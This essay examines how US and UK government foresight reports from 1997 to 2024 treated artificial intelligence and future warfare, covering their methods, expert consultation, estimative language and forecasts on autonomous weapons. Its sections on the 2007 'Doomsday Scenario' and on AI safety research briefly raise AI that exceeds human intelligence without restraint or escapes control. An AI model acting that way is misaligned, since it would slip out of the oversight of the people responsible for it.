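# How government foresight reports have treated artificial intelligence and future warfare

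## What are government foresight reports, and what do they claim to do?

Government foresight reports are public assessments in which a ministry or an intelligence service describes how the world may change over the next 15 to 30 years. The two best-known series are *Global Trends*, from the National Intelligence Council (NIC), the US intelligence body for long-range analysis, and *Global Strategic Trends* (GST), from the UK Ministry of Defence. NATO and the US armed forces publish similar studies. The reports cover population, climate, economics, government, technology and war. Artificial intelligence appears mostly in the chapters on technology and conflict.

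Government foresight reports use strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures, to test plans. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2018) says that without an impartial picture of the future, planners "would assume a future that supports their assumptions and bias". A navy that wants a new aircraft carrier, for instance, will tend to imagine a future in which carriers survive. A foresight team describes four or five different futures and asks whether the carrier is worth its price in each.

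Foresight reports differ from intelligence estimates, although the National Intelligence Council produces both. An estimate answers a narrower question over a shorter period, and the intelligence agencies agree on its text. A 2023 estimate, for example, examined how North Korea might use its nuclear weapons for leverage up to 2030. *Global Trends* covers the whole world over two decades. In its foreword to *Global Trends 2040* (2021), the council called the series "necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments".

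A probability forecast gives the chance that a specific event will happen by a set date, such as a 20 per cent chance of war between two nuclear states by 2035, so that anyone can score it afterwards. Foresight teams seldom make such forecasts, and they do not make defence policy, which commits a government to spend money and raise forces. The UK's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 is policy, while the Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), known as FOEs 2040, describes the conditions in which British forces might have to fight.

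### The working vocabulary

The first British edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2003), has the clearest definitions. A trend is "a discernible pattern of change", such as the rising average age of the UK population. A driver is whatever causes the change, in this case better healthcare. A shock is a low-probability, high-impact event. The report's example, given five years before the 2008 financial crisis, was a collapse of the world financial system that undermines confidence in capitalism.

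"Driver" has since come to mean much larger forces. The ministry's FOEs 2040 lists six, including global power competition, demographic pressure, and "technological advances and connectivity", which includes AI.

A foresight report's horizon is the last year it looks ahead to. The fifth edition of the British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2014) has a horizon of 2045. It identifies trends, projects each one 30 years forward, works out the consequences, combines them into pictures of the world in that year, and draws out what these would mean for defence. By 2018 the ministry had conceded, after feedback from readers, that starting from trends "can give too linear a view of the future", and it added four "future worlds" to show how events might depart from their present course.

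Those future worlds are scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures, usually without probabilities. The NIC's 2021 edition has five. In one, "Separate Silos", the world of 2040 has split into economic and security blocs that concentrate on self-sufficiency and defence. The scenarios come last, after projections of population, environment, economics and technology, and a middle part on how people and states might respond. The council was reasonably confident in the projections but less confident in the middle part, which depends on human choices.

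Estimative language is the set of words that stand for ranges of probability. The National Intelligence Council wrote, for example, that shifting demographic trends "almost certainly will aggravate disparities in economic opportunity" within and between countries. These words are hard to compare across editions because the British scale changed. In 2003, "probable" meant more than 90 per cent and "likely" meant 66 to 90 per cent. In the next public edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2007), "likely" and "probably" both meant anything above 60 per cent. In 2014 the ministry dropped the percentages, saying they "could be misleading and simplistic", but it kept using "likely" and "almost certainly", which have had no defined percentages since then.

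In FOEs 2040, the ministry sorted its conclusions into "good bets", which turned up in every future it examined, "probable bets", which turned up in many, and "high impact, low probability" bets. Recurrence across scenarios is a sensible guide for designing a force, but a weaker guide to probability, because one team's scenarios may all overlook the same thing.

### Who writes them, and for whom

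The National Intelligence Council has published *Global Trends* about every four years since 1997. It times the report for the early months of a presidential administration, when officials are drafting a new national security strategy. The 2021 edition is still the latest public one because the US government withheld the edition due in 2025. The council's Strategic Futures Group signed the 2021 foreword, which states the purpose of the series but gives no example of a strategy that an earlier edition changed.

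The British series goes back to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, which called for a long view of the world in which British forces would operate. The ministry started the programme in 2001, and its first workshops opened on 12 September, by coincidence the day after the 9/11 attacks. Staff at the ministry's small think tank in Shrivenham wrote the reports. It was then called the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre and later became the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC). Norman's *Global Strategic Trends Programme* (2016), a set of slides by a member of DCDC's futures team, gives the centre's staff as 70, 37 of them military. By March 2026 a body called Defence Futures had taken over publishing strategic trends.

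British foresight informs ministers through the National Security Strategy, the periodic defence reviews and the national risk assessment. It also informs the people who design forces. GST describes the world at large, and some editions have been followed by a second document on the conditions of military operations. *Future Operating Environment 2035* followed the 2014 edition, and FOEs 2040 followed the 2024 edition. For the 2018 edition, the ministry instead planned a series of papers on selected implications and expected to keep some of them classified. Military planners draw on this work when they write concepts of how to fight.

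The reports' influence is hard to establish because most claims about it come from the Ministry of Defence, which publishes *Global Strategic Trends* (GST). The 2018 edition quotes one outside judgement, from a House of Commons briefing that called GST "one of the main contributions" to the making of the UK's 2015 strategy. Early findings from the seventh edition, published in 2024, contributed to the Integrated Review Refresh, the government's 2023 update of foreign and defence policy, so officials were using the analysis more than a year before the public could read it.

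| Series | Edition | Published | Horizon | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | *Global Trends 2010* | 1997 | 2010 | 13 |
| US | *Global Trends 2015* | 2000 | 2015 | 15 |
| US | *Global Trends 2020* | 2004 | 2020 | 16 |
| US | *Global Trends 2025* | 2008 | 2025 | 17 |
| US | *Global Trends 2030* | 2012 | 2030 | 18 |
| US | *Global Trends 2035* | 2017 | 2035 | 18 |
| US | *Global Trends 2040* | 2021 | 2040 | 19 |
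| UK | First | 2003 | 2030 | 27 |
| UK | Second | 2005 (internal only) | not public | – |
| UK | Third | 2007 | 2036 | 29 |
| UK | Fourth | 2010 | 2040 | 30 |
| UK | Fifth (GST 5) | 2014 | 2045 | 31 |
| UK | Sixth (GST 6) | 2018 | about 2050 | about 30 |
| UK | Seventh (GST 7) | 2024 | 2055 | 31 |

Official sources disagree about the early British editions. A Cabinet Office blog post, *Horizon Scanning* (2014), dates the first one to 2010, but a document dated 2003 exists. The blogger may have counted from the first edition with "Global" in its title. In GST 7, the Ministry of Defence called the 2010 edition the third, but its web page for that edition, *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* (2010), calls it the fourth. The numbers differ because the second edition, which the timeline appears to place in 2005, had only a limited internal circulation, according to the 2016 slides. Counting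 only public editions makes the 2010 edition the third, but it would also make the 2018 edition the fifth, and GST 7 lists that one as the sixth.

The horizons matter for any test of accuracy. Four American editions have now reached theirs. No British edition will reach its horizon before 2030, although the 2003 edition also looked at 2015 and the 2007 edition at the point 15 years ahead.

### What the disclaimers rule out

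Nearly every edition opens by warning that it does not predict the future. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2014 that GST "does not attempt to predict the future – it cannot", and the 2024 edition started from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible". The NIC's stated goal in 2021 was "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040". In *The Joint Operating Environment* (2010), a comparable study for the US armed forces, U.S. Joint Forces Command said more bluntly that it expected to get the future somewhat wrong and hoped "to avoid being completely wrong".

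It would also be a mistake to quote either series as the position of the British or US government. The 2014 and 2018 British editions represent the view of DCDC and "do not represent the official policy" of the government or the ministry. *Global Trends* is likewise the NIC's own perspective, neither US policy nor the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies. The British series is closer to the government than its disclaimer suggests, though. The professional head of the British armed forces and the ministry's top civil servant signed the forewords of GST 6 and GST 7 and commended both editions to their readers.

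The reports contain many definite predictions despite the first warning, which, taken literally, would make them impossible to refute. It is fair to mark these predictions right or wrong. In 2003 the Ministry of Defence wrote that the oil producers' group OPEC "will" raise its share of world production above 50 per cent by 2015, and on that edition's scale "will" meant certainty. The actual share in 2015 was a little over 40 per cent. In 2007 the ministry wrote that most people would live in towns and cities by 2010, and they did.

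Scenarios should be judged more leniently than predictions. If one scenario doesn't happen, that counts for little against the report. It counts for more if events fall outside the whole range of scenarios, because planners who relied on that range would have prepared for the wrong things. A report that leaves out a large development altogether fails at its own aim of reducing surprise.

Rear Admiral Chris Parry, who ran DCDC in 2007, acknowledged in the foreword to that year's edition that his team might have overestimated the pace of short-term change and underestimated the scale of long-term change. He wrote that it was "difficult, indeed reckless" to imagine a world that differed from the present in its fundamentals. This explains why a foresight team leans towards gradual change, and such a team would find a technology that advances in jumps hardest to describe.

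### Terms for AI and weapons

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds them. Researchers and companies disagree about where both thresholds lie. The Ministry of Defence's FOEs 2040 uses the two terms without defining them, and judges a move from AGI to ASI "feasible by 2040". Without definitions, it will be hard to tell in 2040 whether that judgement was right.

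A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. People usually describe human control over such weapons by where the human is relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. For example, a gun that protects an airbase against drones has a human in the loop if it tracks a drone and waits for an operator to approve the shot. It has a human on the loop if it fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The human is out of the loop if nobody takes part once the gun is on. By this definition, the gun is autonomous whether the human is on the loop or out of it, a point that people debating "human control" often blur.

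FOEs 2040 has a further stage, "human-starting-the-loop", which it also does not define. The phrase suggests that a person launches an operation and then leaves the machines to complete it.

### Capability pace and adoption pace

People who ask how fast AI will change war usually confuse capability pace, which is how fast AI systems improve, with adoption pace, which is how fast armed forces buy, field and learn to use them.

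In the 2007 British edition, the Ministry of Defence wrote that weapon systems can take more than 15 years to design and acquire, and may then serve for 20 to 30 years, some of them for up to 50. If a ministry had begun designing a warship in January 2007, when that edition came out, and had taken 15 years, the ship would have entered service in 2022. In November of that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI language models to a mass public. The ship would stay in service until some time between 2042 and 2052. If AI developers released a stronger model every six months over that period, the ship would serve through 40 to 60 generations of models.

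The gap is widest in this example, but the pace of adoption varies greatly with the kind of equipment. A navy can put new software on an old ship, and an army can buy small drones in months. Adoption also requires crews to train with a new system and commanders to decide what they will trust it to do.

Some of the forecasts concern how fast a technology will improve, and others concern how fast it will be adopted. In 2003 the British team made a forecast about capability. It was sure that computer processors would be faster by 2030 and suggested that they would beat Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2014 the ministry made a forecast about adoption when it said it thought unmanned systems were likely to be as common as computers by 2045. Rapid progress in AI research bears directly on forecasts of capability but much less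 on forecasts of adoption, because a force may leave a working technology unused for years, or may rush a crude one into service within weeks if it is losing a war.

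## Who is consulted, and how does expert opinion become a published judgement?

A few officials write each foresight report, and they rely heavily on others for judgements about technology and war. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) describes this most clearly. It projected population and natural resources mainly by extending existing trends, while many of its judgements on science, technology and the nature of conflict were "a distillation of views of experts". It called these judgements "more speculative" than the population projections. Judgements about AI in war are of this speculative kind, so it matters which experts the officials asked and how they used the answers.

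### From the first scan to clearance

The work begins with horizon scanning, in which officials search research, statistics and news for signs of change. The Ministry of Defence put an "extensive horizon scan" at the core of its analysis for FOEs 2040. American officials also reread earlier editions of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* report for lessons, as they explained in the foreword to the 2021 edition.

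Officials then commission papers on subjects they cannot cover themselves. The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* lists 14 outside organisations that did research for the 2021 edition, including the think tank RAND and the forecasting company Oxford Economics.

Specialists also meet in workshops, often to react to a short paper or a set of scenarios. For the 2021 edition, the State Department hosted dozens of workshops and other exchanges, and contractors ran simulations and scenario exercises on the main uncertainties. The council's staff also talked to people abroad, whom US embassies helped them find. The embassies' help gave the staff local knowledge, but it probably also let diplomats influence who was consulted.

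A few people turn all this material into a draft. In the preface to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008), Thomas Fingar, then the council's chairman, wrote that "no one contributed more than did Mathew Burrows", a member of the council's staff.

Outside specialists comment on the drafts. In October 2000, a group that included Joseph Nye of Harvard and Jessica Mathews of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the draft of that year's edition, which came out two months later. Bencala (2008), in *Review of the National Intelligence Council's Global Trends 2025 Report*, described a similar meeting at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, on 24 July 2008, where experts on environment, population and security reviewed two chapters of an intermediate draft. The chapter on scarce resources was third in that draft but fourth in the published version, behind a chapter on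 rising powers, so the council was still rearranging the report in the last four months before publication.

Figures can also change before publication. On its project web page, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* team gave a preliminary estimate that the world would have 1.5 billion more people. The published figure was 1.2 billion.

The final step is clearance for publication. The National Foreign Intelligence Board, on which the heads of the US intelligence agencies sat, approved the 2000 edition, but John Gannon, then the council's chairman, wrote that the council itself was responsible for the conclusions. GST 7 also places sole responsibility for its text on its authors. Outside experts advise on these reports, but officials decide what goes in and do not publish a record of the advice they reject.

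### From American specialists to worldwide outreach

For the 1997 edition, the council drew mainly on the intelligence agencies' expertise, with some outreach to other parts of the US government and to American academics. Bencala noted that the edition grew out of conferences the council held with the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research body of the US Department of Defense.

For the 2000 edition, the National Intelligence Council brought in many more outsiders, most of them American. It began with two workshops on drivers and alternative futures and then, by its own list, co-sponsored 13 major conferences. Five of them were about war, weapons or the defence industry. At one, "Out of the Box and Into the Future", military officers and scientists discussed the far future of warfare. Another, in London, was about the transformation of defence companies.

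The council held six seminars on five continents for the 2004 edition. It also lent several unfinished scenarios to CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, for a 2004 conference on the changing nature of warfare. In one of them, "Pax Americana", the United States would act as "the regional sheriff", which would place heavy demands on its armed forces. "Pax Americana" and "Davos world", both suggested by the council, became scenarios in the published edition.

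By 2008 the council was sharing several drafts over the internet and thanking "literally hundreds" of experts. It singled out two workshops, one at a Chinese government think tank in Beijing and one in Stockholm, for bringing in international views of strategy. In May 2011 the council's Strategic Futures Group sponsored a two-day workshop in California on future warfare, which the Naval Postgraduate School's *Global Trends and the Future of Warfare 2025* records.

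The largest American figure is for the 2017 edition of *Global Trends*, which drew on conversations with more than 2,500 people "from all walks of life" in more than 35 countries, according to the official announcement published in Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*. The National Intelligence Council gave no total for the 2021 edition, but the foreword mentions high school students in Washington, civil society organisations in Africa, business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America.

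This growth widened the range of countries and occupations more clearly than it widened technical knowledge. A trade unionist in Nairobi may know better than anyone in Washington how workers in Nairobi will react to automation, but is unlikely to know how fast machine learning is improving. Most of the scholars whom the council thanked by name in 2021 study international politics. John Ikenberry, a Princeton professor of that subject, helped to lead workshops over three years of research, and the council listed 38 other scholars who took part.

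### The workshops on future war in spring 2008

Three workshops from 2008 show unusually clearly how opinions about war end up in a published report. The council's Long-Range Analysis Unit asked a consultancy, the Long Term Strategy Group, to run them. Its Jacqueline Newmyer and Stephen Rosen organised the meetings and wrote up the results.

In March, participants considered the security environment of 2025 and produced three scenarios: a baseline and two variations, which the organisers called "excursions". On 4 April, technical experts met in Burlington, Massachusetts, to work out what fighting might look like in each scenario. The National Intelligence Council's report of the meeting, *The Character of Conflict in 2025*, explains that the organisers had sent them a short paper on trends in conflict. On 5 May, regional experts met in Arlington, Virginia. Newmyer and Rosen's *Regional Conflict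 2025* (2008) reports that they worked through four new scenarios in which missiles and weapons of mass destruction spread across the region from Egypt and Turkey to Pakistan.

Each meeting therefore started from what an earlier group had settled. This let the organisers narrow their focus from the whole world to particular wars in about two months. It also gave the March group a great deal of influence. A weapons engineer who arrived in April and thought the baseline was wrong had one day to say so, and the agenda for that day was built around the baseline.

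In their final report to the council, *2025 Security Environment*, Newmyer and Rosen (2008) mixed the participants' views with their own. They developed themes that the participants had not had time to finish, described surprises that the scenarios did not cover, and proposed early-warning indicators.

When the council published *Global Trends 2025* that November, it called the workshops "critical to advancing our thinking" on future security and the changing character of conflict. It did not attribute any passage to them, so readers have to judge their influence by comparing the two texts.

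| Subject | Final report on the workshops | Published *Global Trends 2025* |
|---|---|---|
| War between states | Becomes rarer and less important in the baseline | Potential is greater than the council expected in its previous edition |
| Civil wars and armed groups | Could grow in scope and intensity as technology spreads and populations change | Irregular warfare will be a key characteristic of conflict in 2025 |
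| Nuclear weapons | More nuclear-armed actors could destabilise the zone from the eastern Mediterranean to Pakistan | Risk of a Middle Eastern arms race; stable deterrence is uncertain |
| AI | No mention in the summary of findings | One mention, together with robotics, in a box on the character of conflict |

The nuclear finding has the closest match. The National Intelligence Council wrote that if Iran developed nuclear weapons, a few of its neighbours would probably seek nuclear capabilities too. It doubted that several nuclear states in the Middle East would naturally settle into the stable deterrence that existed for most of the Cold War, because a government with nuclear weapons might think it "safe" to sponsor terrorism or small attacks. The experts had discussed the same problem, in nearly the same region, in May. The match does not prove that the workshops were the source, since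 Iran's nuclear programme was already a leading concern in Washington.

The passages on armed groups also describe the spread of technology. The council expected irregular fighters to gain from portable precision weapons, satellite phones and commercial encryption.

The workshop findings and the published edition give different impressions of the risk of war between states. Both could be right, because the risk could be higher than the council had expected in 2004 and still be falling. But the council also refused to rule out a return to arms races, territorial expansion and military rivalry, and a planner who read only the published edition would have worried more about such wars than one who read only the workshop findings. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports the council's caution.

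The mention of AI probably had another source. For science and technology, the National Intelligence Council also used the firm SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, experts at the National Security Agency and workshops with Toffler Associates, a consultancy. On its project page, the council linked to material from a separate conference on disruptive civil technologies, dated 10 April 2008. Posting such material let readers compare the raw discussions with the official judgements.

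### Numbers and techniques in GST 7

The Ministry of Defence reported much larger consultation figures for *GST 7* than the Americans had for any edition. It engaged more than 10,000 people and 47 academic institutions, visited 40 countries in person or by video, and gathered more than 60 research papers. Officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden worked in the British team.

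The ministry did not define "engaged". The word could cover a researcher who wrote a paper, an official who gave an hour's interview and a student who answered a survey, so the British figure of 10,000 and the American figure of 2,500 are not comparable. Neither figure is the number of people who were asked about AI.

Small groups within the team each took a region, a theme or a shared space such as the Arctic or cyberspace. They collected data, held workshops and looked for trends, then examined each trend's effects on society, the economy and the environment. The ministry wrote that the team often tested its findings, especially those on emerging technology, with specialists and then checked them again for contradictions.

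One technique was cross-impact analysis, which identifies the trends that most affect the others. An analyst takes the trends in pairs and asks how strongly each would affect the other. *GST 7* has a chart of 22 trends, each of which could affect the other 21, making 462 possible effects. One of the trends is that societies and economies will become more automated and more dependent on AI. An analyst might ask whether this trend will widen inequality, and whether inequality will in turn speed up or slow down automation. The ministry drew only the medium and strong effects on its chart and did not print individual experts' scores.

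The team also drew causal loops, diagrams in which an effect feeds back into its own cause. If one state buys autonomous drones, its rival may buy more, which gives the first state a reason to buy again. The loop shows why a change might accelerate. Neither technique shows when a change might happen unless someone estimates how long each step takes.

Other methods included surveys, statistical modelling and a literature review that used AI. The ministry also allowed the team to test large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and the team cross-checked everything the models produced. The ministry published no results from this trial, so it is unclear whether the models' output included anything the staff had missed.

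The bibliography lists 40 of the papers. Postgraduate interns at DCDC wrote 16 of them. No title contains the words "artificial intelligence", though there are papers on Mongolia and on solid waste management. The closest papers are a 2023 study of information technology by the ministry's laboratory and a 2021 paper on the future of work by Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist. Only four of the 40 are dated 2023, so nearly all the listed research is from 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, or earlier.

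Judging by the titles, the ministry seems to have treated AI mainly as part of other subjects. The titles are imperfect evidence, because a study of information technology out to 2055 must deal with AI, and more than 20 papers are not on the list. Treating AI this way is reasonable for studying its effects on work or cyber security, but it leaves nobody responsible for estimating how quickly AI itself will improve.

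### A narrower circle for FOEs 2040

The Ministry of Defence consulted a narrower group for FOEs 2040. It held internal and external workshops with people from defence and from science and technology organisations, and also drew on allied governments. The team then tested the implications for defence against the five future worlds in GST 7. The ministry did not give the number of participants, workshops or papers.

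The report's list of contributors has 14 entries, all of them government bodies or parts of NATO. They include the British armed services, the intelligence community, the ministry's laboratory, NATO's Allied Command Transformation and the US Department of Defense. The others are defence organisations from Canada, Singapore, Japan, Australia, Brazil, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Air Vice-Marshal Mark Ridgway, the officer responsible for the report, wrote in the foreword that publication was an invitation to industry, academia and others to "examine, challenge and contribute". For most of them, that invitation came after the ministry had made its judgements.

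Many of the same allied organisations had helped with GST 7. The British and American series also draw on each other. The NIC thanked DCDC for its help with the 2021 edition, and the British team worked with foresight specialists in the United States. When these reports agree about AI, that is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

### Are AI developers and safety researchers on the lists?

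The acknowledgements of *Global Trends 2040*, GST 7 and FOEs 2040 list no company whose main business is building AI models and no organisation devoted to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some individuals listed in the first two reports did know the field.

The National Intelligence Council thanked Jason Matheny for advice and early reviews. Matheny had run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funding body, and then founded a Georgetown University centre that studies AI and security. The same paragraph includes a "Jeff Alsott", probably a misprint for Jeff Alstott, who had managed research programmes at IARPA. Among those who wrote papers, organised workshops or gave presentations, the council thanked James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey and later at Google, and DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the US government. So the council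 had access to people who followed AI closely, but they were a handful of the more than 100 people it named.

*GST 7* acknowledges three Microsoft employees: Bob Cargill, Sarah Armstrong-Smith and Stuart Aston. Microsoft develops AI and was a major investor in OpenAI at the time, but the ministry did not give their jobs or say what they advised on, which may have been cyber security. Other companies listed include Shell, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Lockheed Martin Space and Reaction Engines, a British aerospace firm. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is also listed, but its AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023, is not listed separately.

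FOEs 2040 has no AI developer or safety body among its 14 entries, although it includes the ministry's judgement on superintelligence by 2040. Staff at the ministry's laboratory or in the intelligence agencies may have supplied that judgement, and some of them may be well informed, but readers cannot tell who supplied it or how much they knew.

The council wrote that it could not thank everyone in its acknowledgements, and the ministry wrote that it lacked the space to do so. AI companies may have advised officials in private. But the council said that it had chosen the people and organisations whose contributions were "particularly important", and the ministry described its GST 7 list in similar terms, so AI companies were probably not a main source for either report.

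Which experts to consult depends on the kind of forecast. Procurement officials and serving officers can best judge how quickly armed forces will adopt AI, because they know how long it takes to test a weapon and train a crew, but they are poorly placed to judge how quickly the technology will improve. Developers see systems months before the public does, although they profit from high expectations. Safety researchers study how AI systems fail or escape control, which would help a ministry decide how far to trust those systems in combat. An advisory group for a report on AI and war would ideally include all of them, since each can correct some of the others' mistakes.

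### What the methods leave out

Readers of these reports rarely learn how much the experts disagreed. If 15 of the 20 experts at a workshop expect armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons slowly, and five expect a rush within ten years, an official might write that adoption "is likely to be gradual, though it could accelerate". That summary would be just as fair if the split were 11 to nine, but a planner might prepare quite differently in the two cases.

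In its 2008 edition, the National Intelligence Council reported that experts disagreed about al-Qaeda. Most expected the struggle against the group to go on indefinitely, while others thought it might soon decline. The council credited the theory behind the minority view, that terrorism comes in waves of up to 40 years, to David Rapoport of the University of California, Los Angeles. The box on the changing character of conflict, two pages later, includes no opposing view. In GST 7, the ministry pointed out some contradictions between the evidence and prevailing opinion, but it did not say how many of its advisers took each side.

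Critics have often had to publish outside the official reports. After the 2000 edition, the Wilson Center's *The U.S. National Intelligence Council's Global Trends 2015* printed excerpts, outside commentaries and a response by Ellen Laipson, then the council's vice chair. A policymaker who read only the official report would have missed this debate.

The reports also don't include individual forecasts, so nobody can check later which advisers were right. In 2000 the council listed the changes since the 1997 edition and admitted that it had not foreseen the financial crisis of 1997–98, but it was assessing the report as a whole, not individual advisers. It therefore has no published record of which engineers have been right about military robots, for example, to help it decide whose advice to weigh more heavily.

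Finally, the reports give no numerical probabilities for AI milestones. In FOEs 2040, the Ministry of Defence classed the arrival of superintelligence in place of AGI as "high impact, low probability". "Low" could mean one per cent, which a defence planner might set aside, or 20 per cent, which would be foolish to ignore.

Other foresight teams publish more about how their experts' answers were divided. In the survey for the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025*, 58 per cent of participants expected AI to have a positive effect, on balance, on global affairs over the next ten years. The question was vague, but the figure shows that a large minority did not share this view. A 2024 report by the UN Environment Programme gave more detail. According to Globaia, an organisation that converted the results into data, the report used a Delphi survey, in which experts usually answer anonymously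 over several rounds, and showed how the answers were spread over seven levels from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

The officials have a serious case for preferring breadth. Peter Olive, who led the British programme until July 2024, wrote in Asia Times that GST 7 offers five scenarios to stop governments from building strategies on "only a preferred future". If a ministry learned that one scenario had a 60 per cent chance, its staff might plan for that one and neglect the rest. The National Intelligence Council argued that wide consultation challenged its assumptions and exposed its blind spots. A panel of AI engineers would probably not have thought of the mineral shortages, ageing populations or quarrels within alliances that may determine which armed forces can use AI at all.

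Percentages can also give a false sense of precision. Nobody has a long record of forecasting artificial general intelligence, so an average of 30 guesses is still a guess. A percentage adds little on a question such as whether an alliance will survive until 2050, which may depend on the choices of a few leaders who are now at school.

These reasons support writing scenarios, but they do little to justify withholding the experts' estimates. A ministry could survey its advisers anonymously on when an armed force will first use a large swarm of drones that choose their own targets, and print the full range of answers beside the scenarios. If the answers ran from 2028 to 2050, readers would see how uncertain the estimates were. A navy ordering a ship to enter service in 2040 would still learn that some advisers expected such swarms to be in use by then.

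## What did the reports say about AI and war between 1997 and 2014?

AI was a minor subject in these reports before 2014. The National Intelligence Council mentioned it only once in its 2008 edition. The British editions, however, contain some definite statements about it. In 2003 the Ministry of Defence wrote that AI might allow machines to make tactical decisions without people by 2030. In 2014 it wrote that some countries might replace large numbers of soldiers, sailors and airmen with robots by 2045, although it expected Western governments to leave military decisions to humans.

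### 2003: humans out of the loop by 2030

In the first British edition, the seventh of 18 findings on science and technology is about weapons that people control from a distance or not at all. The Ministry of Defence wrote that remotely controlled systems "will become prevalent in all environments" for advanced armed forces and would probably be widely armed by 2015. It also wrote that by 2030 AI "may technically allow fully independent tactical decision-making", with humans out of the loop. Tactical decisions are those a unit makes during a fight, such as which vehicle to attack and when to withdraw.

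The word "technically" makes this a forecast about capability. The ministry expected ethical and legal objections to using such machines, but still thought the technology could "fundamentally change the nature of combat".

The ministry was much surer about remote control than about AI. It used "will" and "likely" for remote control but "may" for AI, and "may" was not on that edition's scale of probability. The nearest entry, "possible", covered everything below 66 per cent, so a reader could not tell whether "may" meant a chance of one in 20 or better than even.

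The ministry also listed "widespread autonomous decision making" by computers as a possible shock, a category it defined as improbable, along with a cyber attack that brings down air traffic control and a medical breakthrough that slows ageing. The shock is consistent with the finding, because a missile battery that picks its own targets is much narrower in scope than computers making decisions throughout a society. But the ministry did not explain where it drew the line between the two.

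In its legal findings, the ministry predicted pressure to extend the law on weapons to imprecise weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, blast weapons, and lethal weapons used where non-lethal ones are available. It did not include autonomous weapons, although it expected law to be one of the main obstacles to them.

The ministry gave more attention to other technologies than to AI. None of the 16 overall trends it drew from its findings names AI. It gave biotechnology as its example of a dangerous new technology, and it identified space and cyberspace as new environments for conflict. The military findings mainly cover American precision strike, the American lead in battlefield information, and the spread of what the ministry called weapons of mass effect, including nuclear and biological ones. It thought terrorists or other non-state groups were likely to acquire such weapons before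 2015. Only the last of the 18 military findings discusses remote and autonomous systems, which the ministry thought may increasingly shape combat after 2015.

The Ministry of Defence recognised that adopting new technology would be a problem. It wrote that the greatest risk to UK security was that the world would change faster than the country could "acquire and/or apply resources" to respond. It said defence would have to exploit innovations quickly, fit new technology into old systems and keep enough trained scientists and engineers to maintain a technical lead. The ministry gave this advice about technology in general and did not apply it to AI.

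### 2007: lethal force without human intervention

In the next public edition, the Ministry of Defence discussed AI under cognitive science, among the risks of new technology, in the implications for defence and in the list of shocks.

The ministry treated AI as an application of cognitive science, the study of how minds work. It wrote that "soft" AI was already well established in computer networks that diagnose their own faults and reconfigure themselves, and that networks that repair themselves were likely within ten years. It also wrote that, before 2035, scientists might map the functions of the human brain and achieve "the replication of genuine intelligence", a term it did not define. It rated this outcome "possible", which in 2007 meant a chance above 10 per cent but below the 60 per cent needed for "likely".

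The statement about weapons is stronger. The ministry thought that AI, combined with robots and other autonomous systems, was "likely to enable the application of lethal force without human intervention". It was more confident and more explicit about killing than in 2003, but it no longer gave the date of 2030. The only time limit was the whole edition's horizon of about 30 years.

The ministry therefore thought autonomous killing more probable than genuine intelligence. That order makes sense, because a weapon that fires at any radar of a certain type doesn't need to understand what it is doing. But the ministry expected autonomous killing to follow from "the effective replication of human judgement processes". A machine would need something like human judgement to tell whether a soldier is surrendering or reaching for a weapon. In the quoted sentence, the ministry did not distinguish simple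 autonomous weapons, which need little intelligence, from machines that could take over a soldier's decisions.

The Ministry of Defence also described how AI would change armed forces that kept humans in charge. As software made equipment easier to operate, training would shift from operating it to judging when and how to use it. A radar operator, for instance, might spend less time learning the controls and more time learning how to deal with an aircraft whose crew does not answer the radio. The ministry expected this shift to change how many people the forces needed and how they organised command.

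It also warned of the dangers of depending on machines. Criminals, terrorists and other opponents would probably exploit weaknesses in the AI that managed information and supported decisions. Forces that relied on unmanned and remote systems could also become more vulnerable to "traditional, mass warfighting" and to irregular fighters. For example, an army that had replaced most of its infantry with a few expensive machines might struggle against an enemy with plenty of ordinary soldiers. As machines did more of the fighting, people would ask more often who was accountable for what the machines did.

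The most extreme passage describes a shock called the "Doomsday Scenario". The ministry reported an argument that AI could become superior to human intelligence "but without the restraining effect of human social conditioning". It also reported fears that genetic modification might run out of control and that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, might harm the environment. It wrote that such developments could destroy humanity. The scenario takes up one paragraph, and the ministry did not estimate its likelihood or connect it with the military uses of AI that it described elsewhere.

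The ministry called it "difficult and foolish" to forecast breakthroughs in any depth, but it described two alternatives to the pace of technological change it mainly expected. Innovation might stall at a temporary "technology ceiling", or an early success in a field such as quantum computing might accelerate it. Either way, the ministry expected existing equipment to become obsolete sooner than before. Slow procurement would then hurt advanced forces most, because poorer states could buy new technology without first modernising a large stock of old equipment.

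In 2007 the ministry still did not treat AI as the leading military technology. It expected nanotechnology to underlie many breakthroughs. The military pages and the shocks in its report deal mainly with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, information warfare, electromagnetic pulse weapons that destroy electronics, and the military use of space.

Judging by the Ministry of Defence's summary, technology was even less prominent in the fourth edition, published in January 2010. The forces the summary lists are climate change, inequality, population growth, scarce resources and the shifting balance of power between states.

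### GST 5: robots in the chapter on work

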